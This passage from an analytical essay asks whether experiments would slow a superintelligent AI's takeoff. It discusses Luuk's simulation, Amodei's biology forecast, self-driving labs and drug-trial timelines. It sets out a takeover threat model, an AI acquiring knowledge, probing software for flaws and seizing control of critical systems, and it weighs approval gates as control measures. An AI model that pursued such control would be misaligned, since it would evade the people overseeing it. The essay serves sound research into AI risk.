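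He had a point, because critics had assumed that the only way to the answer was to simulate the physics, and AlphaFold predicts protein structures without doing so. An argument that a problem takes too much computation may fail because someone finds a way to solve it without that calculation. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, cite AlphaFold as the leading case of a neural network that predicts very accurately without an explicit formula. Kohli (2026), of Google DeepMind, describes protein folding as one of science's "root node" bottlenecks, and success with it has encouraged researchers to look for others.

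But AlphaFold relied on earlier experiments. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, where scientists had been collecting experimental results since 1971 and which held roughly 170,000 structures. It also compares each protein with related sequences from other organisms, which give evidence of the changes a protein can undergo during evolution and still function. With this data, AlphaFold made it possible to skip millions of further experiments of the same kind.

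That matters for Drexler's stiffer machines, which have no comparable archive. Evolution left no record of diamond gears, and laboratories haven't spent fifty years measuring them. Shalyt and colleagues make a similar distinction in physics, where learned predictors do best when data are plentiful, while the deepest new theories have often begun where data were scarce or misunderstood. A planner that stayed with proteins would already have most of the data it needed, but one that moved to new materials would have to collect the data itself or trust its simulations.

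Even new protein designs still have to be tested in a laboratory. Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023), who introduced the design program RFdiffusion, tested fewer than a hundred designs for each of several target molecules and found that about 19 per cent bound their target. Earlier methods had often required researchers to screen thousands. RFdiffusion greatly reduced the amount of testing, but one round of experiments was still necessary because the program could not show for certain which designs would bind.

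A whole machine is harder to design than a single protein because its parts all have to work together. If a design rests on 40 independent judgements, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right, the machine has about a 13 per cent chance of working. A planner that can't improve those odds by thinking can order 30 different designs at once. If their failures are unrelated, there is about a 98 per cent chance that at least one works. That would be success after one round of testing, which is close to what Yudkowsky's argument requires, although the length of the round depends on the laboratory and, for anything medical, on the patients. But if all 30 designs rely on the same wrong value for a force between atoms, they will all fail, and the planner will have to measure that force.

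## A simulated researcher that must test its guesses

A planner that has to measure things can still choose what to measure first, and a more intelligent one should choose better. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk of the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu simulates a researcher who tests one hypothesis after another, and uses the simulation to estimate how much time better choices could save. He concludes that wherever a plan needs new physical technology, experiments would delay even a superintelligence by months or years.

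### Separating intelligence from knowledge

Luuk complains that takeoff arguments often conflate getting smarter with learning more. He defines a system's accessible knowledge as the relevant facts it can read with its initial access. Facts on a public website count, but facts in a password-protected database don't, and neither do facts that someone would first have to establish in a laboratory. If the system breaks into the database, Luuk treats that as a gain in control, which he defines as the set of actions the system can carry out.

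Intelligence, in his sense, is skill at choosing what to test. Two systems with the same accessible knowledge and computing budget each submit a ranked list of hypotheses. An agreed experiment accepts or rejects each hypothesis, and higher-ranked ones carry more weight. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a system whose first and third guesses pass scores 4 out of 6, while one whose second and third pass scores 3. The more intelligent system is the one with the higher average score over many such tasks.

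Luuk sums up a system's effect on the world as IKC + KC + C, where I, K and C stand for intelligence, knowledge and control. The terms cover, in order, a system that discovers something new and uses it, one that follows an existing recipe, and one that just has access to powerful controls. Intelligence appears in the formula only multiplied by knowledge and control, which expresses Luuk's main idea that it achieves nothing without them. He uses the formula to keep track of these cases and doesn't claim that anyone could calculate with it.

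Luuk's example is Archimedes, whom he considers comparable to Einstein in mental power. Archimedes didn't discover relativity, because he had no algebraic notation, calculus, detailed planetary observations or Michelson–Morley experiment. If the road from prehistory to relativity had 1,000 steps, Luuk would put Archimedes at about step 150 and Einstein at 950.

Luuk counts a proposition as knowledge only once an experiment has confirmed it, which is a more contentious definition than it looks. Under this definition, reasoning alone can never add to a system's knowledge of the physical world, however good it is. He points out that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012. But a planner doesn't always need a physicist's standard of proof. If it is 99 per cent sure that an alloy will hold, it can build with the alloy and accept the risk. A plan that relied on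 many such beliefs would still need some tests, but the planner could choose which ones to run.

### The conditions for a fast takeoff

Luuk then lists conditions that would together be enough for an AI to gain catastrophic power quickly. "Fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slow" means months to years.

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It already has the knowledge its plan needs, or it lacks some of it.
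3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns that knowledge into control over critical systems.
5. Knowledge and control together make it able to carry out the plan.
6. It promptly uses that ability to catastrophic effect.

The second condition is the one that concerns the planner's knowledge. If the system already has what it needs, it can skip the third condition and go straight to gaining control. Luuk imagines an existing machine that could cause a catastrophe and sits behind a narrow authorisation barrier. A system that lacks some knowledge may still be fast if it can find the missing facts inside computers, for instance by probing software for flaws. If it has to invent a physical technology, he argues, the third condition usually fails, which rules out the fast route.

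This makes it easier to see where people disagree. For Bostrom's picture of an Earth covered with solar panels and launchers within weeks to come true, the AI must either already know how to build all of it or be able to find out in days. The list describes only one way for things to go badly, though, and Luuk accepts that a catastrophe could also arrive slowly or by accident.

### A panel of 100 switches

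The simulation resembles a panel of 100 switches. Each switch stands for a hypothesis, and flipping it stands for putting the hypothesis to use. A score between 0 and 1 measures how well the current settings work. Each switch's contribution to the score depends on its own position and the positions of K others. The program looks up these contributions in a table that it fills with random numbers before the run. If K is 6, each switch has 128 entries in the table, one for every combination of seven positions.

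This is an NK landscape, where N is the number of switches. *On Sexual Selection* (2021) credits Kauffman and Levin with introducing the model to study fitness landscapes, which map combinations of genes to an organism's success. When K is 0, the best position for each switch doesn't depend on the others, and the landscape has a single peak. As K rises, a flip that helps now may hurt after another flip, and the landscape becomes rugged, with many peaks. According to *Models of Extinction*, a species that changes one gene at a time climbs to a nearby peak and stops, and its climb gets much shorter as K increases.

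Luuk adds two features to make this resemble research. Some hypotheses are duds that never change the score, and in most scenarios there are nine duds for every real hypothesis. The real ones also have prerequisites, so the agent can't test a hypothesis until it has confirmed the ones it depends on.

At each step, the agent picks a hypothesis and spends a fixed time testing it. If the flip would raise the score, the agent keeps it and may unlock further hypotheses. Otherwise the time is wasted. Luuk represents the agent's intelligence by a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, the agent picks the available hypothesis that would raise the score most; otherwise it picks at random. Luuk sets β at 0.1 for an ordinary agent, 0.9 for a superintelligent one and 1 for a perfect chooser. He also tries two agents that pick almost entirely at random.

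If a fraction r of the available hypotheses is productive, meaning that testing one would raise the score, the agent's chance of picking a productive one is:

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

The first term covers the deliberate picks, which always succeed, and the second covers lucky random ones. The speedup from a better chooser is the ratio of two such chances:

speedup = π(β of the better agent) ÷ π(β of the worse agent)

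If half the hypotheses are productive, the ordinary agent succeeds 55 per cent of the time and the superintelligent one 95 per cent, a speedup of 1.7. If one in a thousand is productive, the chances are about 10 and 90 per cent, and the speedup is 8.9. The speedup can never exceed 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1), however rare productive hypotheses become.

### What the simulations found

Luuk ran each of five agents 100 times in each of six scenarios and recorded how long the agent took to make every discovery open to it. In two of the scenarios, ten hypotheses are approval gates, which take much longer to test because someone has to authorise the work.

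| Scenario | Known at start | Duds per real hypothesis | Time per test | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Perfect chooser | Speedup, ordinary to superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital with approval gates | 10% | 9 | 1 (20 at a gate) | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
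| Physical | 10% | 9 | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical with approval gates | 10% | 9 | 100 (500 at a gate) | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

The first two scenarios differ only in the number of duds. Adding duds raises the speedup from 1.8 to 7.5, but only because the ordinary agent's time more than quadruples. The superintelligent agent also slows slightly, from 12.2 time units to 13.1. Luuk sees a dilemma here for anyone who predicts a fast takeoff. Intelligence makes a big difference only where most ideas fail, and in the physical world those are often the problems where ideas take a long time to test. A superintelligence could therefore be much faster than humans and still take a long time. He accepts that software can be an exception, since a software problem may be full of duds and still allow very quick tests.

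The perfect chooser takes 902 units of time in the physical scenario and 9.4 in the digital one, but it runs about nine tests in both. Nearly all of the gap comes from Luuk's choice to set the length of a physical test at 100 units and a digital test at 1. The units also have no fixed length. The perfect chooser would finish the physical scenario in 15 minutes if a digital test takes one second, but in two and a half years if a physical test takes 100 days. We can't tell from the simulation which is closer to the truth, because that depends on the technology.

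Approval gates make the superintelligent agent's digital run about five times as long and the ordinary agent's only 1.6 times as long. Luuk infers that gates are especially effective against very intelligent systems, which is right in relative terms. In absolute terms, the gates delay the superintelligent agent less, by 41 time units compared with 56, and it still finishes almost three times as fast as the ordinary agent. He concludes that governments and developers should concentrate on restricting what AI systems can do and which critical knowledge they can reach, rather than on limiting intelligence alone.

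### Fifty discoveries in a row

We can use the formula to estimate how long a hypothetical project would take. In this project, one in ten available hypotheses is productive, each test takes 100 days, and the goal requires 50 more discoveries, each dependent on the one before.

- The ordinary agent (β = 0.1) succeeds in 19 per cent of its tests. It needs about 263 tests, which take 72 years.
- The superintelligent agent (β = 0.9) succeeds in 91 per cent. It needs about 55 tests, which take 15 years.
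- The perfect chooser (β = 1) needs exactly 50 tests, which take just under 14 years.
- An all-knowing planner needs no tests.

Making an ordinary agent superintelligent saves 57 years, and perfecting it from there saves just over one more. In this model, further improvement soon helps little because the agent has few bad choices left to eliminate.

The gap between the perfect chooser and the all-knowing planner is odd. Every hypothesis the perfect chooser picks turns out to be right. If it knows that, it learns nothing from its experiments and could act on all 50 discoveries at once. It spends 14 years in the laboratory only because the simulation requires a test for every discovery. Luuk calls this agent unrealistically generous, since it can see the results of experiments that nobody has done.

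The rule is more reasonable if a test also builds something the next step needs. A chemist may have to make a catalyst before using it to make the next material, however certain she is that it will work. But then part of the 100 days is building time, which the all-knowing planner needs too. Applying the model to a real plan would require knowing how much of each test is checking and how much is building.

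### The skill of the human baseline

Luuk's ceiling of 9 comes from the value of β he gave the ordinary agent, which he doesn't calibrate against real researchers. An agent with β = 0.1 finds the best available hypothesis in at least one test out of ten, even among a billion unproductive ones. A real scientist's judgement would presumably get worse as the problem got harder. At β = 0 the ordinary agent chooses at random and only 1/r limits the speedup, so if one hypothesis in a million is productive, a perfect chooser is a million times as fast.

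A perfect chooser's speedup equals the number of tests the baseline needs per discovery, a figure one can look up in some fields. RFdiffusion, for instance, finds a protein that binds its target in about five tries, where older methods often took thousands. Even going from a thousand tries to five is a 200-fold improvement, and RFdiffusion is nowhere near superintelligent. However, proteins are an unusually favourable case because the data on them are so rich.

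If humans are far from the limits of prediction, as *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* suggests, their β is low. But a single value of β may not fit all research. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) describes a "jagged frontier" in which AI tools help much more in some fields and stages of research than in others. It contrasts data-rich biology with physics, where unexplained anomalies are scarce.

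The simulation includes weaker baselines. For an agent with β = 0.0009, the theoretical ceiling on speedup is 1,000, but the largest Luuk observed was 82. One reason is that the largest scenarios contain only 100 real hypotheses and 900 duds, so even an agent that chooses at random works through most of them in about 800 tests. Luuk cites an estimate of 10^33 potentially useful drug-like molecules, which is too many for anyone to work through.

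All this affects the comparison with humans more than it affects the timetable. In the invented project, the superintelligent agent takes 15 years either way, but a researcher who picks at random would need 137 years instead of 72, which makes the agent look about nine times as fast instead of five.

The model also understates the machine's advantage because it leaves out the time spent thinking. Suppose that the ordinary researcher spends 100 days planning and interpreting each test, and the superintelligent one spends none. The human project then takes 144 years, and the speedup doubles to nearly ten. The machine's project still takes 15 years, and to finish sooner it would have to spend less time on tests.

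### Running tests side by side

Luuk's agent tests one hypothesis at a time. If the ordinary agent in the invented project had 30 laboratories and tested 30 different hypotheses in each round, it would have a 99.8 per cent chance of at least one success per round. It would finish in just under 14 years, about as fast as a perfect chooser with one laboratory, so a big budget can make up for poor judgement.

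Extra laboratories can't reduce the project below 50 rounds if each discovery depends on the one before. But if the 50 discoveries form five separate chains of ten, five perfect choosers working in parallel need only 1,000 days, or 2.7 years. The delay depends much more on the longest chain of dependent discoveries than on the total number. Luuk answers this objection by arguing that many important tests have to run in sequence and that a planner needs money and permission to run thousands at once. He's right about both, but the length of the chains depends on the technology, and his simulation draws its prerequisites at random.

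In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) let researchers choose how to arrange their tests. In their model, a human expert or an AI estimates each design's chance of success, and the laboratory tests the most promising one first. It stops when a design works or when the next one's chance of success is too small to justify the cost. Testing in parallel is faster, but it wastes tests because the laboratory can't stop after the first success.

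Agrawal and colleagues also let researchers pay for quicker tests. This helps sequential testing more than parallel testing, and the model has two stable arrangements, slow tests in parallel or fast tests in sequence. Better predictions make investment in testing more worthwhile, so they expect AI and testing capacity to reinforce each other if someone pays for both. Without that investment, researchers may never get much of the benefit of better predictions. The model is theoretical, like Luuk's, but its test time can respond to the quality of the ideas waiting to be tested.

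### Better tests

Luuk keeps test time fixed whatever the agent's intelligence, and he calls this the model's strongest structural commitment. But a planner facing 50 tests of 100 days each would first look for a quicker method. He answers that a new method is itself a hypothesis, which someone has to check against established methods at the old speed. That's true, but the planner has to do this only once. Suppose it spends five 100-day tests developing a method that takes ten days. A perfect chooser then makes its 50 discoveries in another 500 days and finishes in 2.7 years instead of 14. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation can't capture this. How much real laboratories could shorten their tests is an empirical question, and some tests have to wait for a patient to recover or a metal to corrode.

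Each test in the simulation also gives only a yes or no about one hypothesis, which is about as little as a test can reveal. A metallurgist can learn much more from a single sample by making a strip whose composition changes gradually from end to end, so that it covers hundreds of alloys. Luuk argues that more informative results would add little, since the perfect chooser already uses close to the minimum number of tests. But that number is the minimum only because the model requires a separate test for each discovery.

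Some tests may be unnecessary. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, agrees that even a civilisation of brilliant reasoners must sometimes wait for results. But earlier observations often already contain the answer, as in *That Alien Message*, so better thinking can replace a test. AlphaFold did this for protein structures, whereas Luuk's simulated researcher would have had to test each structure separately, because the model leaves out reasoning from earlier results.

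Most of these simplifications make the slow conclusion more likely, but a few make it less likely. In the simulation, experiments never give a false result, equipment never breaks, materials are free, and every useful hypothesis is already on the agent's list. A planner in a real laboratory would lose time because it lacks these advantages. They don't cancel the effect of fixed, one-at-a-time tests, and the model gives no way to tell which effect is larger.

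### How fast could a planner learn?

An earlier LessWrong essay made the same basic argument without a simulation. It uses "superknowledge" to mean the true facts a superintelligent AI would need to devise disruptive technologies. In its example, an AI that has learned all published chemistry designs a self-replicating nanobot, then finds that the design depends on the exact ratio of carbon to calcium in human cell membranes. Nobody has measured this ratio accurately enough, so the AI has to ask someone to do it. The example is made up, and a good designer would look for a nanobot that didn't depend on the ratio. But the essay also proposes two ways to estimate how quickly an AI could acquire superknowledge, and these address what Luuk's model leaves open.

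One way to estimate the speedup is to look at how researchers divide their resources between theory and experiment. If half goes to experiments and AI reduces the other half to almost nothing, research goes twice as fast. In general, the speedup is one divided by the experimental share, so a field that spent 90 per cent of its effort on experiments would speed up by only 11 per cent. The essay calls this estimate extremely conservative, because it assumes that the AI would repeat every experiment humans would have done, including the pointless ones. The estimate also measures resources, but a takeoff depends on time, and an expensive experiment may take much less time than a cheap one.

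The other proposal is to go back over the history of a field such as biochemistry and count the fewest rounds of experiments that could have established it, including only the experiments that turned out to matter. This is the same as asking how long Luuk's perfect chooser would have taken, and the essay offers it as an upper limit on a superintelligence's speed. Such a count would be very useful, even for one field. It wouldn't quite be an upper limit, though, because the historical experiments used the instruments of their day. A superintelligence might have built a better microscope first and then needed fewer rounds.

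In the invented project, the first method keeps all 263 of the ordinary researcher's tests and removes only the thinking between them, which leaves 72 years. The second keeps only the 50 tests that succeeded, which leaves 14 years. The essay doesn't do either calculation for a real field, and it exempts mathematics and most of AI development, where it predicts that researchers will make most of their progress inside computers.

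## A century of biology in ten years

*Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, attempts a rough version of that calculation for biology. Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. He admits that the essay consists of guesses, but he explains what he thinks an AI would have to learn from experiments and why this would take years rather than days.

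The AI Amodei has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Millions of copies run at once, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but can control laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to run. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and his five to ten years begin when it arrives. He doesn't believe it would transform the world within days, because experiments and hardware take time. He finds it equally implausible that so much intelligence would add very little.

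### What a country of geniuses would run short of

An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei asks what would similarly be in short supply once intelligence is abundant, and lists five things:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machines work at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and being cleverer might not help much.
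- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, even an enormous increase in computing power lets a forecaster see only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** Trials have legal requirements and people are slow to change their habits. Amodei assumes an AI that respects such limits.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer needs a minimum amount of energy for every bit it erases.

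This is clearly a bounded-knowledge planner. The list has no separate entry for local knowledge, such as which incubator in a laboratory runs a degree too warm, but a planner that works through human staff can ask them.

Amodei expects some of these limits to loosen over time. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what biologists now learn from live animals, or help reform the clinical trial system. Luuk's simulated researcher could do neither, because the time per test never changed.

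### Where the factor of ten comes from

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools, such as genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. A small number of people make most of them, often more than one each, which suggests skill more than luck. Many came from projects with little money. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

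He also argues that many of them could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it.

The CRISPR case is less clear than this suggests, because some of the 25 years went into producing the data. The system consists of short repeated stretches of DNA separated by other sequences. In 2005 biologists reported that many of these separating sequences matched the DNA of viruses, which they could see only because other people had sequenced the viruses. Two years later, an experiment with yoghurt bacteria confirmed that the system protects against infection. A cleverer biologist would probably still have worked this out sooner. The argument from repeat winners has a similar weakness, since a famous laboratory also attracts more money and better students.

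Ten times as many discoveries would also not necessarily produce ten times as much progress. If half of all progress came from the major discoveries and AI sped up only those tenfold, the total rate would rise 5.5-fold. Amodei would answer that his AI speeds up nearly everything biologists do, and that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries. But it can follow slowly. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published the chemical change that made mRNA vaccines practical, and the first such vaccines reached the public in 2020. Amodei blames delays like this partly on a lack of support from other scientists, which a country of geniuses might not need.

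Amodei is "very skeptical" that the factor could be a hundred, with 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years in five to ten. Since 1,000 years in ten is the same rate as 100 in one, his objection is to the short period rather than the speed. He thinks that experiments have a certain delay and that researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times, whatever else is going on in parallel. As in the invented project with 50 discoveries in a row, extra laboratories can't shorten the longest chain of dependent experiments. If a century of biology contains a chain of 12 experiments that take six months each, it needs at least six years. Nobody has counted the experiments in the real chain, so the figure of five to ten years depends on Amodei's intuition about the field.

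Some readers found Amodei much too cautious. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay objected that he seems to assume AI systems will be only a little smarter than the best humans for the whole five to ten years. Amodei says in a footnote that AI will probably build better AI, but he expects this to matter less than people imagine because other things will be in short supply by then. Another commenter couldn't see how anyone could be confident that AI wouldn't find a way round these bottlenecks with more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. A third suggested that human-like robots alone could speed up physical experiments at least tenfold compared with working through people.

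The suggestion about robots is plausible for work that is mostly handling samples, since robots can work all night, but less plausible for experiments that are mostly waiting. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes or so, while human cells in a dish typically take about a day. A planner could therefore get results about 70 times faster by finding a question it can answer using bacteria, which is the kind of workaround the second commenter had in mind. It would still have to find out at some point what happens in a human being.

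### Learning from use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect change from AI to take decades. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies gradually. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and from the slower adoption of those products by people and organisations. A breakthrough in methods may take months to turn into a product and years to change how a hospital works.

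Their argument about products bears most directly on what a planner knows. A program can learn chess by playing millions of games against itself, because losing does no harm. Developers of self-driving cars couldn't learn that way on public roads. They had to start with a few supervised vehicles, use the data to improve the software, and add more cars only when it was safe enough, so each round of learning had to wait for the one before it. More intelligence might reduce the number of rounds, but the developers would still need to learn some things from how the cars behaved in traffic.

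In September 2025, a guide in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, restated their thesis that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. They apply this even to AI systems that improve themselves, because many of the limits on such systems "are (and should be) external" to them. The phrase "and should be" makes this partly a recommendation. A government can remove some external limits, such as a law that requires a trial, but not others, such as the time a tumour takes to grow back.

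One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes it a technology like any other. Amodei also expects the other bottlenecks to hold AI back heavily at first and less later. A slow first few years would therefore fit all three accounts. Tracking whether the time per experiment was falling would be more informative.

In medicine, the two sides disagree less than their forecasts suggest. Amodei points out that drugs are unusual among new technologies because doctors generally use them once regulators approve them. Slow adoption, which is important to Narayanan and Kapoor's case in other fields, would therefore cause less delay in medicine. The remaining dispute is mostly about how long experiments and trials have to take.

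### Fewer experiments and faster experiments

An AI can shorten research by choosing experiments better, so that fewer are needed, or by making each one quicker. It is often unclear which of these a reported "speedup" measures. The difference matters because better choices eventually stop helping, as in Luuk's simulation, while quicker experiments depend on equipment and on how fast natural processes run.

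The best evidence about the number of experiments comes from self-driving laboratories, where software chooses each experiment and robots carry it out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji et al., 2025) reviewed the published comparisons. Its main measure, the acceleration factor, is the number of experiments a reference strategy needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the guided strategy needs. The median was 6, and the factor tended to be higher for problems with more variables to adjust. If the reference strategy needs 120 attempts to find a sufficiently hard coating, a typical guided search needs 20.

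Each of those 20 attempts still takes as long as before. The comparison is often with random sampling, and an experienced chemist would presumably do better than that, so the advantage over her would be less than sixfold. These laboratories also mostly optimise known recipes, a much narrower job than making one of Amodei's major discoveries.

Delgado-Licona and colleagues (2025) at North Carolina State University built a self-driving laboratory that makes quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals, in a stream of flowing chemicals. Earlier systems of this kind waited for each reaction to settle before measuring it. The new one changes the mixture continuously and measures it as it flows, which yields at least ten times as much data in the same time. The gain came from redesigning the apparatus rather than choosing better experiments, as Amodei's argument would predict, but the method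 works only for reactions that are quick and easy to measure in a tube.

Language models have also started to direct laboratory work. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14 of them. Between 22 and 35 per cent of the individual designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. At those rates, a laboratory would test three to five designs for each success instead of seven to ten. Since laboratories usually test many designs in one batch, this saves more money than time. The models save more time on the design work, which Anthropic says has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. These are the company's own figures, and the "typical" rate comes from other projects, which may have had harder or easier targets.

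OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger experiment in February 2026. They connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory and asked it to lower the cost of making a protein with machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of reactions, robots ran them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the cost was 40 per cent below the previous best. At one reaction a day, the work would have taken almost a century, but the robots ran thousands side by side. OpenAI and Ginkgo compared the result with an earlier published recipe, not with the work of human scientists who had the same robots, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from GPT-5's choices.

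These gains are real but well short of ten years of progress in one. Amodei told the medical news site STAT in July 2026 that AI had not yet reached that rate, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He blamed the limits of current models, researchers' ability to use them and the infrastructure around science. His forecast was always conditional on much more powerful AI, and he repeated it the following month on the social network X, where he said he expected early signs of progress within months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*.

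### The enzyme that two groups found

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a result that it presented as one such sign. Its biologists had asked Claude to search DNA databases for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of the model worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and picked 20 for closer study. An expert would have needed weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

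One of the copies noticed a string of short DNA repeats beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, and Anthropic named it ART. Human scientists then ran the laboratory experiments, and early results suggest that the system might be programmable like CRISPR. Nobody yet knows what ART does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary and said they don't demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

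Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They hadn't published their findings, but for three years they had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key results with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his worry that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists have no access to them.

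Anthropic and Mestre also disagree about what was new. Anthropic accepts that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme and claims only to have recognised the pattern of repeats beside it, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*. Mestre says his group recognised the pattern more than a year earlier by analysing data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic says its AI found by itself, as The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports.

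If Anthropic's account is right, this is good evidence for Amodei's view that many discoveries can be made from data people already have. The rival group's work also supports that view, because two teams would then have independently found the same thing in the same records. Amodei has also mentioned a Stanford team that independently described a comparable system. If Mestre's suspicion is right, Claude started with unpublished expert knowledge that no other searcher had, and the 21 hours are weak evidence of how well it reasons. No public evidence shows that Anthropic used his work. Anthropic could make its account easier to check by publishing the exact prompts, which its report did not describe.

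On either account, Claude's speed depended on other people's experiments. Biologists had collected microbes and viruses from oceans and soil and sequenced their DNA, and others had run the 2022 experiment. Decades of work on CRISPR had shown that repeats beside an odd enzyme might be important. The 21 hours include none of this work, nor the laboratory work needed to find out what ART does. Comparing the 21 hours with Mestre's four years would also be unfair, because his group was doing more than a single database search.

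### Two drug programmes

A new enzyme may eventually lead to a medicine, but the medicine must then go through clinical trials, which take nearly 7.5 years on average according to a policy paper by OpenAI. We can use this figure to see how much a far better designer would help in two hypothetical drug programmes.

In one programme, a company spends 4.5 years finding a drug and 7.5 years on trials, or 12 years in total. An AI system then cuts the 4.5 years to an afternoon. If the trials stay the same, the programme still takes about 7.5 years, so it is only 1.6 times as fast, and even faster design would make almost no difference. In *AI After Drug Development*, Abhishaike Mahajan makes the same point about the whole industry, which he thinks doesn't lack drug candidates. An all-knowing planner would already know that the drug was safe and effective, but it would still need the trials to convince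 a regulator. In this case, the company spends the 7.5 years partly on learning whether the drug works and partly on getting permission to sell it.

That calculation assumes the drug works. Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval. So in the other programme, design again takes no time, but the company tests one drug after another until one works. Suppose a failure takes four years to discover and a success takes the full 7.5.

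- With one drug in ten succeeding, the company can expect nine failures before its success. The programme takes 43.5 years.
- If better prediction raises the success rate to one in two, it can expect one failure, and the programme takes 11.5 years.
- With perfect prediction there are no failures, and the programme takes 7.5 years.

Better prediction therefore saves 32 years here without shortening any trial, far more than faster design saved. This is the strongest case for an AI that knows a lot about biology but not everything. Most of the benefit comes well before prediction is perfect, as it did for Luuk's researcher.

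A rich company would test many drugs at once, though. At the old success rate, 22 parallel trials would give it a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. At the new rate, four would be more than enough. The successful drug arrives after 7.5 years in both cases, so prediction saves the cost of 18 trials but no time. How much prediction speeds up medicine depends on how many trials companies can already afford to run in parallel, and on whether each new drug builds on what the last trial revealed.

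Amodei's forecast therefore depends heavily on shorter trials. If each trial takes 7.5 years, a second fits into his five to ten years only if the first starts almost immediately and fails early. He assumes about one year per drug and "a few tries". With one-year trials, even the company that tests its drugs one at a time and fails nine times before succeeding finishes in ten years. At a success rate of one in two, it needs only two years.

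Amodei thinks one year is realistic because trials are slow mainly when drugs barely work. He is partly right, since the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. His example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators authorised within nine months and, he argues, could have approved in about two months. But those trials also finished quickly because so many people were catching the disease that Pfizer had 170 cases to compare after a few months. A trial of an equally good vaccine against a rare infection could take years.

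Amodei suggested one-year trials again in a 2026 interview. Ruxandra Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that the biggest barriers to progress are rarely a lack of intelligence. The two disagree less about biology than about whether anyone will fix the institutions. Amodei also blames bureaucracy for some of the delay, and he hopes AI will help reduce it.

Drugs against ageing would be the hardest to test quickly, because their main effect takes decades to appear. Amodei proposes finding biomarkers, such as substances in the blood, that show within months whether a person is ageing more slowly. Researchers could then test many drugs in the time that one trial would otherwise take. But they would first have to show that people with better biomarkers live longer. Existing records of blood samples and deaths could provide some of the evidence, though not for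 a drug nobody has taken. Amodei concedes that even if AI did double the human lifespan within his timeframe of five to ten years, people might not know it by then.

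## AI research that depends on its own experiments

AI research is the best example for the view that a planner can lack a lot of knowledge and still move very fast. Testing a new way to train language models takes only computer time, whereas a trial of an anti-ageing drug has to wait for people to grow old. An AI system can write the code for an experiment, run it, read the score and change the design without anyone doing lab work. A failed run usually wastes only computer time, and developers can copy a successful change to thousands of machines at once. The results also feed back into the research, and Good's intelligence explosion depends on this loop.

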